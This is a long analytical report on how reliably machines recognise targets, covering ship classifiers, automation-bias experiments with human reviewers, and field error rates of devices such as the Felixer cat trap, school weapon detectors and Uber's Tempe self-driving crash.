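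Experiments show that image classifiers can rely on the background instead of the object. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, deliberately trained a flawed classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labelled animals by whether the picture contained snow. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. With the most misleading backgrounds, models misclassified up to about 88 per cent of objects they could otherwise recognise. More accurate models tended to depend less on the background, which is some reason to expect that models have improved since then.

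A ship's surroundings can help identify it. Global Fishing Watch's classifier relies almost entirely on them and is right nine times in ten, but its mistakes fall on ships in unusual places. Paolo and colleagues expect it to label some pleasure boats as fishing vessels near cities in rich countries and in the fjords of Norway and Iceland. A similar classifier for whalers would be more likely to mistake a freighter for a whaler if the freighter broke down in whaling grounds. The owners of a craft patrolling those grounds could also count the location twice, by assuming that whalers are common there and then treating the classifier's location-based flag as independent evidence.

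Incidental cues can inflate test results too. A ship that makes several trips may appear in both the training and the test data, and a model can then score well by recognising that particular ship. Nielsen prevented this by putting all of a ship's trips in either the training data or the test data.

### Unknown classes and overconfidence

*Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) notes that neural networks tend to confidently place unknown objects in known classes. Awais and colleagues tested this by leaving one ship type out of training, including it in the test, and measuring whether each model's uncertainty was higher for the unfamiliar ships. In the table, 100 means every unfamiliar ship got a higher uncertainty score than every familiar one, and 50 is what guessing would achieve. Each figure is for the best of the six models.

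| Images | Type left out of training | Uncertainty from softmax | Distance from known types |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSAR-Ship | Cargo | 63 | 60 |
| FUSAR-Ship | Fishing | 42 | 66 |
| FUSAR-Ship | Tanker | 43 | 88 |
| OpenSARShip | Cargo | 46 | 58 |
| OpenSARShip | Fishing | 75 | 83 |
| OpenSARShip | Tanker | 58 | 48 |

In three of the six cases the softmax figure is below 50, so even the best model tended to assign higher confidence to ships of a type not in its training data than to ships of the types it was trained on.

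The last column uses a different measure, the distance between the network's internal description of a ship and the average description of each known type. This measure usually did better, but it failed on tankers in the coarse images and was close to chance at spotting ordinary mistakes among familiar types in the same collection. Both columns also overstate performance because they show the best of six models, picked after the answers were known. A developer would have to choose a model without knowing which unfamiliar ships it would encounter.

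*Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) cites earlier work that found that better classifiers also tend to be better at detecting unknown objects. The ship results don't fit this pattern well. Prithvi ranked last of the six models at ordinary classification on both collections, but it was the best at detecting unfamiliar tankers in the sharp images. Six models are too few to settle whether the correlation holds.

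Overconfidence also affects familiar classes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the networks of the time were often more confident than they were accurate, and that a simple rescaling closed much of the gap. But the rescaling is fitted to one set of images, and Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that it fell short when the data differed from that set. Letting a model abstain when its confidence is low therefore works only if its confidence drops on the cases it gets wrong.

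Calibration also depends on the base rate. Global Fishing Watch adjusted its scores on the assumption that half of all vessels fish. When the team raised the share of fishing vessels in the calibration data to two thirds, the model labelled 77 per cent of untracked ships as fishing vessels. When they lowered it to one third, the figure was 63 per cent. There are about 30,000 untracked ships at any moment, so switching between these two mixes changes the label of roughly 4,000 of them.

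### Weather, distance and noise

Small ships are easy to miss in coarse images. Paolo and colleagues checked their radar detections against ships that had an AIS position within two minutes of the image. The system found more than 95 per cent of ships over 50 metres long and about 80 per cent of those between 25 and 50 metres, but the rate fell steeply for shorter ones. Wind makes small ships harder to find, because a rough sea reflects more of the radar signal. Ships less than a kilometre apart are also harder to detect. These misses could endanger a bystander even when the craft has identified a whaler correctly, because a rule against firing when another vessel lies within a mile cannot protect a vessel the radar has missed.

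Noise in radar images can also cause false detections of ships. Sea ice reflects radar strongly and can look like a vessel. A car on a coastal motorway can appear to be in the water, more than a kilometre from the road, and large ships can produce faint copies a few kilometres away. Global Fishing Watch removed about 1 per cent of its detections because they might be road vehicles and another 0.5 per cent because they might be copies. The problem is worse near the shore because rocks, piers and bridges also return signals. The winner of xView3 scored 0.77 for detecting objects overall but 0.53 within two kilometres of land.

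### Deliberate changes of appearance

Small changes to an object can mislead a classifier without misleading a person. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. In 84.8 per cent of the video frames, the classifier gave the sign the wrong label the researchers had chosen. They had designed the stickers with full knowledge of the network, which an opponent at sea may not have. A pattern that works on a camera also might not affect radar.

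Classifiers can also err when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes ImageNet-A, a test set of "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. The patrol craft's classifier could likewise mistake an undisguised freighter for a whaler.

### Newer models on older tests

Older tests remain difficult for newer networks. xView, a collection of overhead images from 2018, contains many kinds of vehicle, aircraft and ship. In *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), the best network reached an F1 of only 0.34 across all of xView's object types. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports 78 per cent accuracy for maritime vessels in the same collection. The 2026 test was easier,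 so the difference does not show a year of progress. It merged ten kinds of vessel into one class and counted a detection as correct if it overlapped the labelled box by just over a tenth. A patrol craft that had to identify one kind of ship would face a task closer to the 2025 test.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, don't need a fixed list of classes. A user could ask one whether a ship is a whaler, and it could answer "I can't tell". *MarineEval* (Wong, To and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 such models on 2,000 questions about marine images and found that they could not answer specialist questions reliably. This is weak evidence about ships, since the questions covered marine research in general and the models are older than those of 2026. The training material is a likely cause of difficulty. *Semantic-Aware Ship Detection with Vision-Language Integration*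 (2025) reports that collections pairing satellite images with text mostly describe whole scenes and give little detail about particular kinds of object. Its own collection of detailed ship descriptions has 2,611 entries, which is small for the field. Results for the latest general models on xView3 or the two radar collections are hard to find, so it is unclear whether these models share the older failures.

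### From test scores to use at sea and in war

How testers divide their data between training and testing affects what a good score means. *VesselBench-800K* (2026) splits one pool of images at random, which gives every method the same test but mainly measures performance on more images of the same sort. Global Fishing Watch left a half-degree gap on the map between its training areas and its test areas. A score from separated areas is better evidence of how a model will perform in new waters, though the images still come from the same satellites.

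Global Fishing Watch had no suitable radar images of the Antarctic, where whaling fleets once did much of their hunting, and xView3 covered mainly European and West African waters. The ship tests also used satellite images, while the patrol craft would view a ship from the side, at close range, with its own radar and cameras, so it might do better or worse than these models.

War adds conditions that the ship tests did not include, such as smoke, jamming and opponents who change tactics after each attack. A good test score also does not settle whether attacking a correctly recognised object would be lawful. Wood and colleagues argue that one can rarely tell from a military system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter more.

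The tests are also far too small to show that a detector meets the whaling example's standard of one wrong flag in about 525,000 harmless ships. Global Fishing Watch's 14,100 test cases included about 7,500 non-fishing vessels. Even a perfect score on those would have shown only that the rate of wrong flags was probably below one in 2,500.

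## Experiments on people who check the machine's choice

A duty officer could check every ship that a patrol craft's classifier flags before the craft fires. This protects a misidentified ship only if the officer rejects the flag. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, can defeat the check in two ways. In an error of commission, the officer acts on wrong advice, for example by approving the shot because the screen shows "whaler", although there are passengers on deck. In an error of omission, the officer fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, the ship may really be a whaler, but the radar has missed a small boat behind it, and the officer doesn't look for one because no alarm has sounded.

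People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice that is better than their own judgement. Distrust of machines protects bystanders only when the machine has misidentified them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the US cruiser Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

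### Random advice about simulated targets

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested errors of commission with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 people online. In each session, a simulated drone flew itself to 12 places. At each place, the participant saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

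The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but its advice was random. It disagreed with half of their answers, regardless of whether the answers were right.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
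| Firing decisions that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answers and became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. A machine that makes the same mistake as a reviewer can therefore make the reviewer more confident in it. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed 65 per cent of their answers when a plain machine disagreed through a text box, and 68 per cent when a talking humanoid disagreed. Participants were less willing to abandon a first answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which is more reassuring for bystanders.

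Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty, but that would have been hard to do. Two independent judges who are each right 72 per cent of the time disagree in about 40 per cent of cases, or roughly five places out of 12, and the robot disagreed at six. Nobody told the participants which answers had been right. If the robot had been as accurate as they were, its answer would have been as likely to be right as theirs whenever the two disagreed. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their mistake was to believe it was competent without evidence, and a duty officer who has never seen the classifier's error rate in local waters could easily do the same.

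### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these rounds, they received advice after answering and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively tested or still in testing.

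Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure isn't comparable with the 58 and 67 per cent in the drone experiments, because it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them. Keeping an answer doesn't show good judgement here either, because participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing.

The researchers also scored each person's background in AI from a short quiz, what they had heard about the subject, and their experience of programming and of AI products. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate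 their understanding of it. But this measure counts good and bad advice alike, so people who change more answers may be using good advice. A smaller analysis is more informative because it separates changes that corrected a mistake from changes that introduced one. Among people who did badly in practice, the share of corrections rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

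### Whether trained people do better

None of these volunteers was a trained crew member, so the results may not apply to real crews. Holbrook and colleagues accept that their memory task does not resemble military identification, and call for tests with soldiers and police. Some evidence suggests that experiments on volunteers overstate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. The studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none.

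Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the others. The cadets had also got more answers right during practice, 77 per cent against 52 per cent, but the gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Training may explain the gap, but the cadets volunteered, had not yet become officers, and took the test three years after the public did, by which time AI was more familiar.

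The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful because the analysis may include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. It covers 516 trials by cadets, about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. If it includes all those rounds, many of the apparent rejections came from cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

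*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger military study, also found aversion. It used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially if many civilians might be harmed. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) says he and his co-authors found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

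An officer who approves fewer strikes of every kind will prevent some mistakes without detecting any, so willingness to approve a strike doesn't measure the ability to notice a wrong target. Shereshevsky also reports that more detailed information removed the difference between human and machine sources. This is an improvement only if the detail helped participants tell right targets from wrong ones.

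In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked people whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with and without software that labelled objects on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes. This fits the drone experiments, in which laboratory participants who resisted the robot had started out more confident (66 out of 100) than those who gave in (49). A duty officer would be more likely to need help with a blurred ship at night than with one in plain view.

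In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical decisions, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. This is weaker evidence, because people may not notice or admit that they have deferred to a machine. None of the newer military studies found as much deference as Holbrook and colleagues did, but none repeated their task, and in the aircraft experiment even cadets sometimes accepted advice they could have seen was wrong.

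### What makes reviewers rely on the machine

Time pressure probably increases reliance, though these experiments don't isolate its effect. In the nine-country study, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time and also obscured the aircraft more, so either could be the cause. Holbrook's participants had no time limit for thinking about the final photograph, and they still gave in to the machine more than half the time.

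Heavy workloads could have a similar effect by leaving less time for each case. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale with a human team that finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. Even without breaks, one officer reviewing all 50 in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each. Neither the drone nor the aircraft experiment tested how a reviewer's accuracy changes over such a shift.

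A more accurate machine can make the reviewer less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. When most flags are false, as in the whaling example, a duty officer soon learns to doubt them. If the classifier improves until it is wrong only once a year, the officer may no longer be checking its flags when it wrongly flags the freighter.

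People who are good at the task rely on advice less. In the nine-country study, those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than 2 percentage points overall, but had a larger effect on people who already trusted AI. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or machine, had been tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response would be sensible if the description were honest, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. A classifier that displays 97 per cent confidence that a freighter is a whaler could mislead a careful officer in the same way.

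The way software presents its recommendations may also affect how people use them. In a controlled study, the National Intelligence University (2023) found that self-described non-experts accepted recommendations more readily when the software varied how it presented them. Experienced professionals were more accurate with better-explained recommendations, though they used them grudgingly.

A common proposal is to have reviewers judge before they see the machine's answer. Participants in both the drone and the aircraft experiments did this, so neither experiment can show whether the reverse order would have been worse. The drone results do show that judging first is not enough if reviewers can then change their minds. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They did not test these measures on targets, but they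 cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals.

### Warnings that never come

Researchers in this area have paid less attention to errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues say that their design could not detect them, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The drone experiment had the same limit, because the robot always gave an opinion. Neither result therefore shows whether an officer would notice the small boat behind the whaler if the software had drawn no box around it.

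In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes a related problem at a larger scale, in which software determines which options reach a commander. A duty officer who sees only the ships the classifier has flagged can reject a false positive, but can't notice that a ferry has disappeared from the radar track, or that a better candidate is two miles away, unless the screen shows them.

### Making review an independent check

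Deference to the machine quickly reduces the value of a second opinion. Suppose that a duty officer judging alone would approve 90 per cent of whalers and 5 per cent of other ships, like the independent camera considered earlier. The officer reviews the 12 or so ships that the machine flags in a season, but sometimes defers to it and approves one they would otherwise have rejected.

| How often the officer gives in | Harmless ships disabled per season | Share of approved ships that are whalers |
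|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.5 | 77% |
| 8% of the time | 1.3 | 58% |
| 18% of the time | 2.2 | 44% |
| 60% of the time | 6.2 | 23% |

The 8 and 18 per cent rates come from the aircraft task and the 60 per cent is close to the laboratory result for drones, so these figures are only illustrative for ships. Even at the cadets' rate, the craft would disable more than twice as many harmless ships as it would with a fully independent officer.

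To judge independently, the officer needs to examine the original images and the surrounding sea before seeing the machine's label or score, and to record a judgement that they cannot later change to match the machine's. If the two disagree, the craft should hold fire while someone gathers more information. The officer also needs evidence that the classifier did not use, such as a radio call or a recent photograph from another source. Otherwise the officer may repeat the classifier's mistake even without automation bias.

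A second officer helps only if they judge the target independently. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes flight crews who followed wrong automated cues more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked less with one another before deciding. Two officers looking at the same highlighted ship could likewise make the same mistake.

The owners can measure how well the review works by planting false flags among the real ones, with the launcher disconnected, and by sometimes suppressing a warning that the officer should not need. If the officer rejected all of 59 planted freighters, the owners could be 95 per cent confident that the officer would approve fewer than one in 20 such freighters as targets. The planted cases would have to look like the classifier's real mistakes, arrive at the usual pace, and give the officer no hint that they were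 a test.

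## Civilian machines: pest control, weapon detectors and driverless cars

Feral cats prey on native mammals and birds across Australia. Rangers there use the Felixer, a box beside a track that identifies passing cats and squirts poison gel onto them without human approval. It also photographs the animals it does not spray, so researchers can work out how often it is wrong. Published error rates from the field exist for few machines that act on targets by themselves.

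### A trap that recognises cats

The Felixer has four lidar sensors, which measure distance with a laser, pointing across the track in a diamond pattern. Two of them, the activation sensors, are at the height of a cat's body. The sensor above them detects taller animals, and the one below detects animals with short legs. The device fires only if an animal breaks both activation beams at once, at about the same distance, without breaking the top beam or blocking the bottom one for longer than a walking cat's legs would. The animal must also move at about the speed of a cat or a fox, the device's other target. *Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming "Trap"* (Read, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of a version whose target profile was a body between 230 and 460 millimetres high, over 250 millimetres long and more than 60 millimetres off the ground.

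The gel contains sodium fluoroacetate, a poison usually called 1080. The cat licks the gel off its fur and typically dies within hours. In a photo-only mode, the device classifies animals but doesn't fire, which lets researchers test it on protected species.

Read and colleagues ran the first field trials of the Felixer grooming trap at five sites in South Australia. Moseby, McGregor and Read (2020), in *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, then set 20 traps in a fenced desert reserve, and Landscape South Australia's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete* describes a trial on a Kangaroo Island farm. Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, tested the traps in photo-only mode, mostly in Tasmania. Wayne, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23*,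 compared a conservative setting with a looser standard one in Western Australian forest. *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) describes the longest trial, which lasted 30 months in the New South Wales desert.

| Trial | Cat passes labelled as targets | Other passes labelled as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Read and colleagues | 82% | 21 of 218 tammar wallabies, 11 of 62 poultry, 8 of 189 kangaroos, 2 of 25 dogs |
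| Moseby and colleagues | 77% | None of 1,024 |
| Landscape South Australia | 13 of 20 cats | None of more than 1,300 |
| Rickards and colleagues | 48% | 122 of 528 Tasmanian devils, 3 of 25 wombats, 1 of 507 spotted-tailed quolls |
| Wayne and colleagues, conservative | 31% when armed | 1 in 4,296 detections |
| Wayne and colleagues, standard | 42% when armed | 28 in 3,733 detections |
| Pedler and colleagues | 26% | 11 of about 16,300 |

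In the New South Wales trial, cats and foxes made up only about 7 per cent of the 17,425 recorded events, but 293 of the 304 firings, or 96 per cent, were at cats or foxes. The share of wrong firings stayed low, even though targets were rare, because the device fired at only about one non-target in 1,500. (The paper's discussion gives this rate as 0.03 per cent, but its counts come to about 0.07 per cent.) The wrong firings hit eight red kangaroos, a smaller kangaroo called a euro, a bilby (a small burrowing marsupial) and a tumbleweed rolling past in a dust storm.

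The device achieved this by letting three quarters of the cats go. That is reasonable for a trap that stands in one place for months, because a cat that walks past today may well come back. The patrol craft's owners could be equally strict if the whalers were likely to return.

In Western Australia, loosening the profile to the standard setting raised the share of cats targeted from 31 to 42 per cent but made wrong choices about 30 times as common. The likelihood ratio fell from roughly 1,300 to 56. The 1,300 figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single error, but the New South Wales results show a similar pattern. The looser setting there roughly doubled the share of cats fired at and raised the share of kangaroo passes that ended in a firing from 0.4 to 2.25 per cent.

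### Other animals shaped like cats

The Tasmanian results show that an average error rate can hide large differences between species. Tasmanian devils are close to cats in size, shape and gait, and the device labelled them as targets in 23 per cent of their passes, about half the rate for cats. A Felixer with an excellent record in the desert would therefore be a poor choice for most of Tasmania. The researchers also expected problems with spotted-tailed quolls, which weigh about as much as cats. But quolls have shorter legs and usually run past with their feet bunched together or off the ground, and the device made one mistake in 507 passes. The team could not have predicted this from weight alone, so it had to test each species.

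Mistakes also come from how people set up the site. Most of the wallaby errors in the first South Australian trials occurred at one location, where a rock blocked the bottom sensor. In New South Wales, the device shot the bilby after staff had smoothed the track to look for footprints, which changed the ground in front of the device. In *The bush turkey among the cats* (2025), the anthropologist Mardi Reardon-Smith describes a ranger in a Queensland rainforest levelling the earth with a shovel so that the lasers would work. The makers had designed the device for deserts, and when rangers took it to wetter places, it fired at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs.

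The harm from a wrong firing depends on the species. Fluoroacetate occurs naturally in some Australian plants, and many native animals tolerate it. According to Pedler and colleagues, a 25-kilogram red kangaroo would have to swallow the contents of ten cartridges to get a dose that kills half of such animals. The figures in the Tasmanian study imply that one cartridge would be enough for an eastern grey kangaroo of the same weight, if it licked off all the gel. For a devil over about 1.9 kilograms, one cartridge contains less than that dose, though it could still make the animal ill. An error rate of one in 1,500 is hundreds of times higher than the rate needed in the whaling example, but spraying a red kangaroo does far less harm than leaving sixty people adrift.

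The device also never fired at a person. It recorded 269 passes by people in the first South Australian trials and 273 in New South Wales. Even if the versions in the two trials were equally accurate, 542 passes without a firing would show only that the true error rate is probably below one in 180. People's safety therefore also depends on other precautions. Rangers put the boxes on remote or closed tracks, usually with warning signs. Read and colleagues calculated that an 18-kilogram child would have to swallow three of the larger doses then in use to receive a lethal amount.

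### Adding a camera that recognises animals

Newer Felixers combine the lasers with image recognition. In New South Wales, this model fired at 44 per cent of passing cats and at nothing else in 601 nights. The older models fired wrongly 11 times in about 4,700 nights. At that rate, 601 nights would produce an average of 1.4 wrong firings, with about a one in four chance of none. The result is encouraging but does not yet show that image recognition reduces errors.

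Page reports in *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* that cat activity fell during a trial of the newer model, which ran for just over a year in Western Australia in 2025 and 2026, but scientists were still analysing the data. The NESP Resilient Landscapes Hub's *Evaluating the effectiveness of Felixer™ devices to control feral cats and foxes* (2025) calls for rigorous field evidence from a range of habitats before widespread use. According to Reardon-Smith, users generally run the device without poison for several months at each new site, until it stops mistaking other animals for cats. A national parks employee complained to her that everyone wants the output but no one wants to train the algorithm.

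The machine did not always kill the cats it recognised. Three of nine firings at cats wearing satellite collars failed to kill. In one case a spring released too slowly, and in another the software fired 60 milliseconds late, so the gel missed. Across the main part of the trial, staff knew of 24 cats that survived being fired at, 18 of them because someone had not loaded enough poison cartridges. The researchers could separate these failures from recognition errors only because they had tracking data as well as photographs.

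### Robots that inject starfish

The crown-of-thorns starfish eats coral, and divers on the Great Barrier Reef kill it by injection. Matthew Dunbabin and his colleagues at Queensland University of Technology built an underwater robot, COTSbot, to do the same. At first a robot could only look for starfish, because killing one then meant injecting each of its arms, of which it may have 20. ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish* reports that the early detector, which searched for a spiky texture, was only about 65 per cent accurate, partly because some corals are also spiky.

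Later versions used machine learning, and a single injection of bile salts replaced the injections into each arm. The researchers supervised COTSbot's work on the reef before they let it operate alone. Feras Dayoub, who worked on the machine, told Cosmos that the goal was to avoid any false positives (*Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*). COTSbot's successor, RangerBot, was 99.4 per cent accurate, according to its developers.

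That figure is less informative than the Felixer counts because it does not give the share of harmless objects that the robot would inject, and harmless objects far outnumber starfish on a reef. If the robot made mistakes on 0.6 per cent of both starfish and everything else, and one object in 1,000 were a starfish, about six in seven injections would go into something else. The real share of wrong injections may be much lower, especially if the robot looks at each object several times, but a published count is hard to find. The Great Barrier Reef Foundation describes trials on the reef in January and February 2025 that compared how well different monitoring tools detect starfish, not how often a robot injects the wrong thing.

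### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

The weapon detectors that schools use only raise an alarm, so the harm from a false positive depends on what people do next. Baltimore County, Maryland, has used software from the company Omnilert since 2023. The software searches video from more than 7,000 school cameras for guns, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. Even one false alarm per camera per year would mean about 19 a day.

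On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Omnilert's weapon-detection software labelled his crisp packet as a possible gun. Omnilert later blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way he was holding it. The company said its reviewers had confirmed the image before passing it to the school district's safety staff. The safety staff looked at it and cancelled the alert.

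The school's principal, Kate Smith, did not know the alert had been cancelled and reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local station. According to district records cited by Particle News, which summarises other outlets' reporting, the software raised the alert at 7.04 p.m., staff had cancelled it by 7.06, Smith reported it at 7.17, and the police arrived at about 7.23. If these times are right, the district had correctly cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before officers pointed guns at a student.

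Allen told The Baltimore Banner that he had finished eating and put the packet in his pocket when several police officers pulled up and ordered him to the ground. They handcuffed him, searched him and found only the packet.

Two groups of people reviewed the same image and reached opposite conclusions. The company's reviewers agreed with the software, perhaps because of automation bias or perhaps because the packet looked like a gun in that picture. The second review caught the mistake, but the cancellation didn't stop the principal from acting on the alert. Better image recognition would have prevented this incident. A procedure that sent every cancellation to everyone who had received the alert would also have prevented it, and would help with future false alarms whatever their cause.

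The company and the school district both said that the technology had worked as intended. That claim is defensible if the software's job is to send doubtful images to people, but when people reject a false alarm, the system has to ensure that the response stops. Maryland's inspector general for education later investigated, and the district told The Baltimore Banner that it would adopt the resulting report's recommendations and had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November. The inspector general rejected the claim by Allen's family and others that the software had been racially biased against a black student, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. One false alarm could hardly settle that question. Settling it would require comparing false-alarm rates for different groups of students across many cameras.

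Independent figures on such detectors are scarce. In the summer of 2024, New York police tested a different technology, Evolv's walk-through scanners, in subway stations. In nearly 3,000 searches, the scanners gave 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns, so about 9 per cent of the alarms were correct. In December 2025, a camera system from another company, ZeroEyes, mistook a clarinet for a gun at a Florida middle school, and the school went into lockdown.

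### The Tempe crash, second by second

A driverless car has to recognise people to avoid them, not to target them, so the error that kills a bystander is a false negative, while a false positive makes the car brake unnecessarily. Its recognition software can still fail in much the same way as a weapon's, and investigators have reconstructed one such failure in unusual detail.

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The street was lit and dry. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the car's data, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* traces how the software labelled her.

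| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
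| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time and kept tracking her. But each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes this as resetting the tracking system. The software then had only her current position, so it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted for a moment, the software predicted that she would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It therefore repeatedly failed to predict her steady movement across the road.

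Uber's software never labelled the woman its car hit as a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The car could have avoided her without classifying her correctly if the software had kept a record of her earlier positions. The car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, and a car travelling at that speed can stop in about 30 metres with hard braking on a dry road.

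At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds, it calculated that she was moving into the car's path and that steering would no longer work. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because the system had produced false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. By the end of it, even maximum braking could not prevent a collision, and in that situation the car was designed only to sound a warning and slow gradually. The operator took the wheel an instant before the car hit her at about 39 miles an hour.

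Uber had thus reduced the harm from false positives by accepting more harm from false negatives. A rough calculation suggests that braking at 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact would not have avoided the collision, but would have cut the speed to below 20 miles an hour.

The delay made sense only if the operator was watching the road. According to Fortune (2019), she was watching a video on a mobile device, and less than five months earlier Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before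 the original impact. Uber made this estimate already knowing the details of the crash, so it is weak evidence of how the new software would have handled an unfamiliar situation.

### Driverless cars since then

The Tempe software is no longer in use, as Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. After the crash, the NTSB (2019) asked the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require a safety report from every company testing driverless cars on public roads. NHTSA (2020) replied the following March, and the reports stayed voluntary. Since 2021, however, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems.

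These crash reports do not show how often recognition fails. Companies have to describe the crash, but the form has no field for how the software labelled the people and objects around the car. The data also omit miles driven, so a company with more crashes may have more cars on the road.

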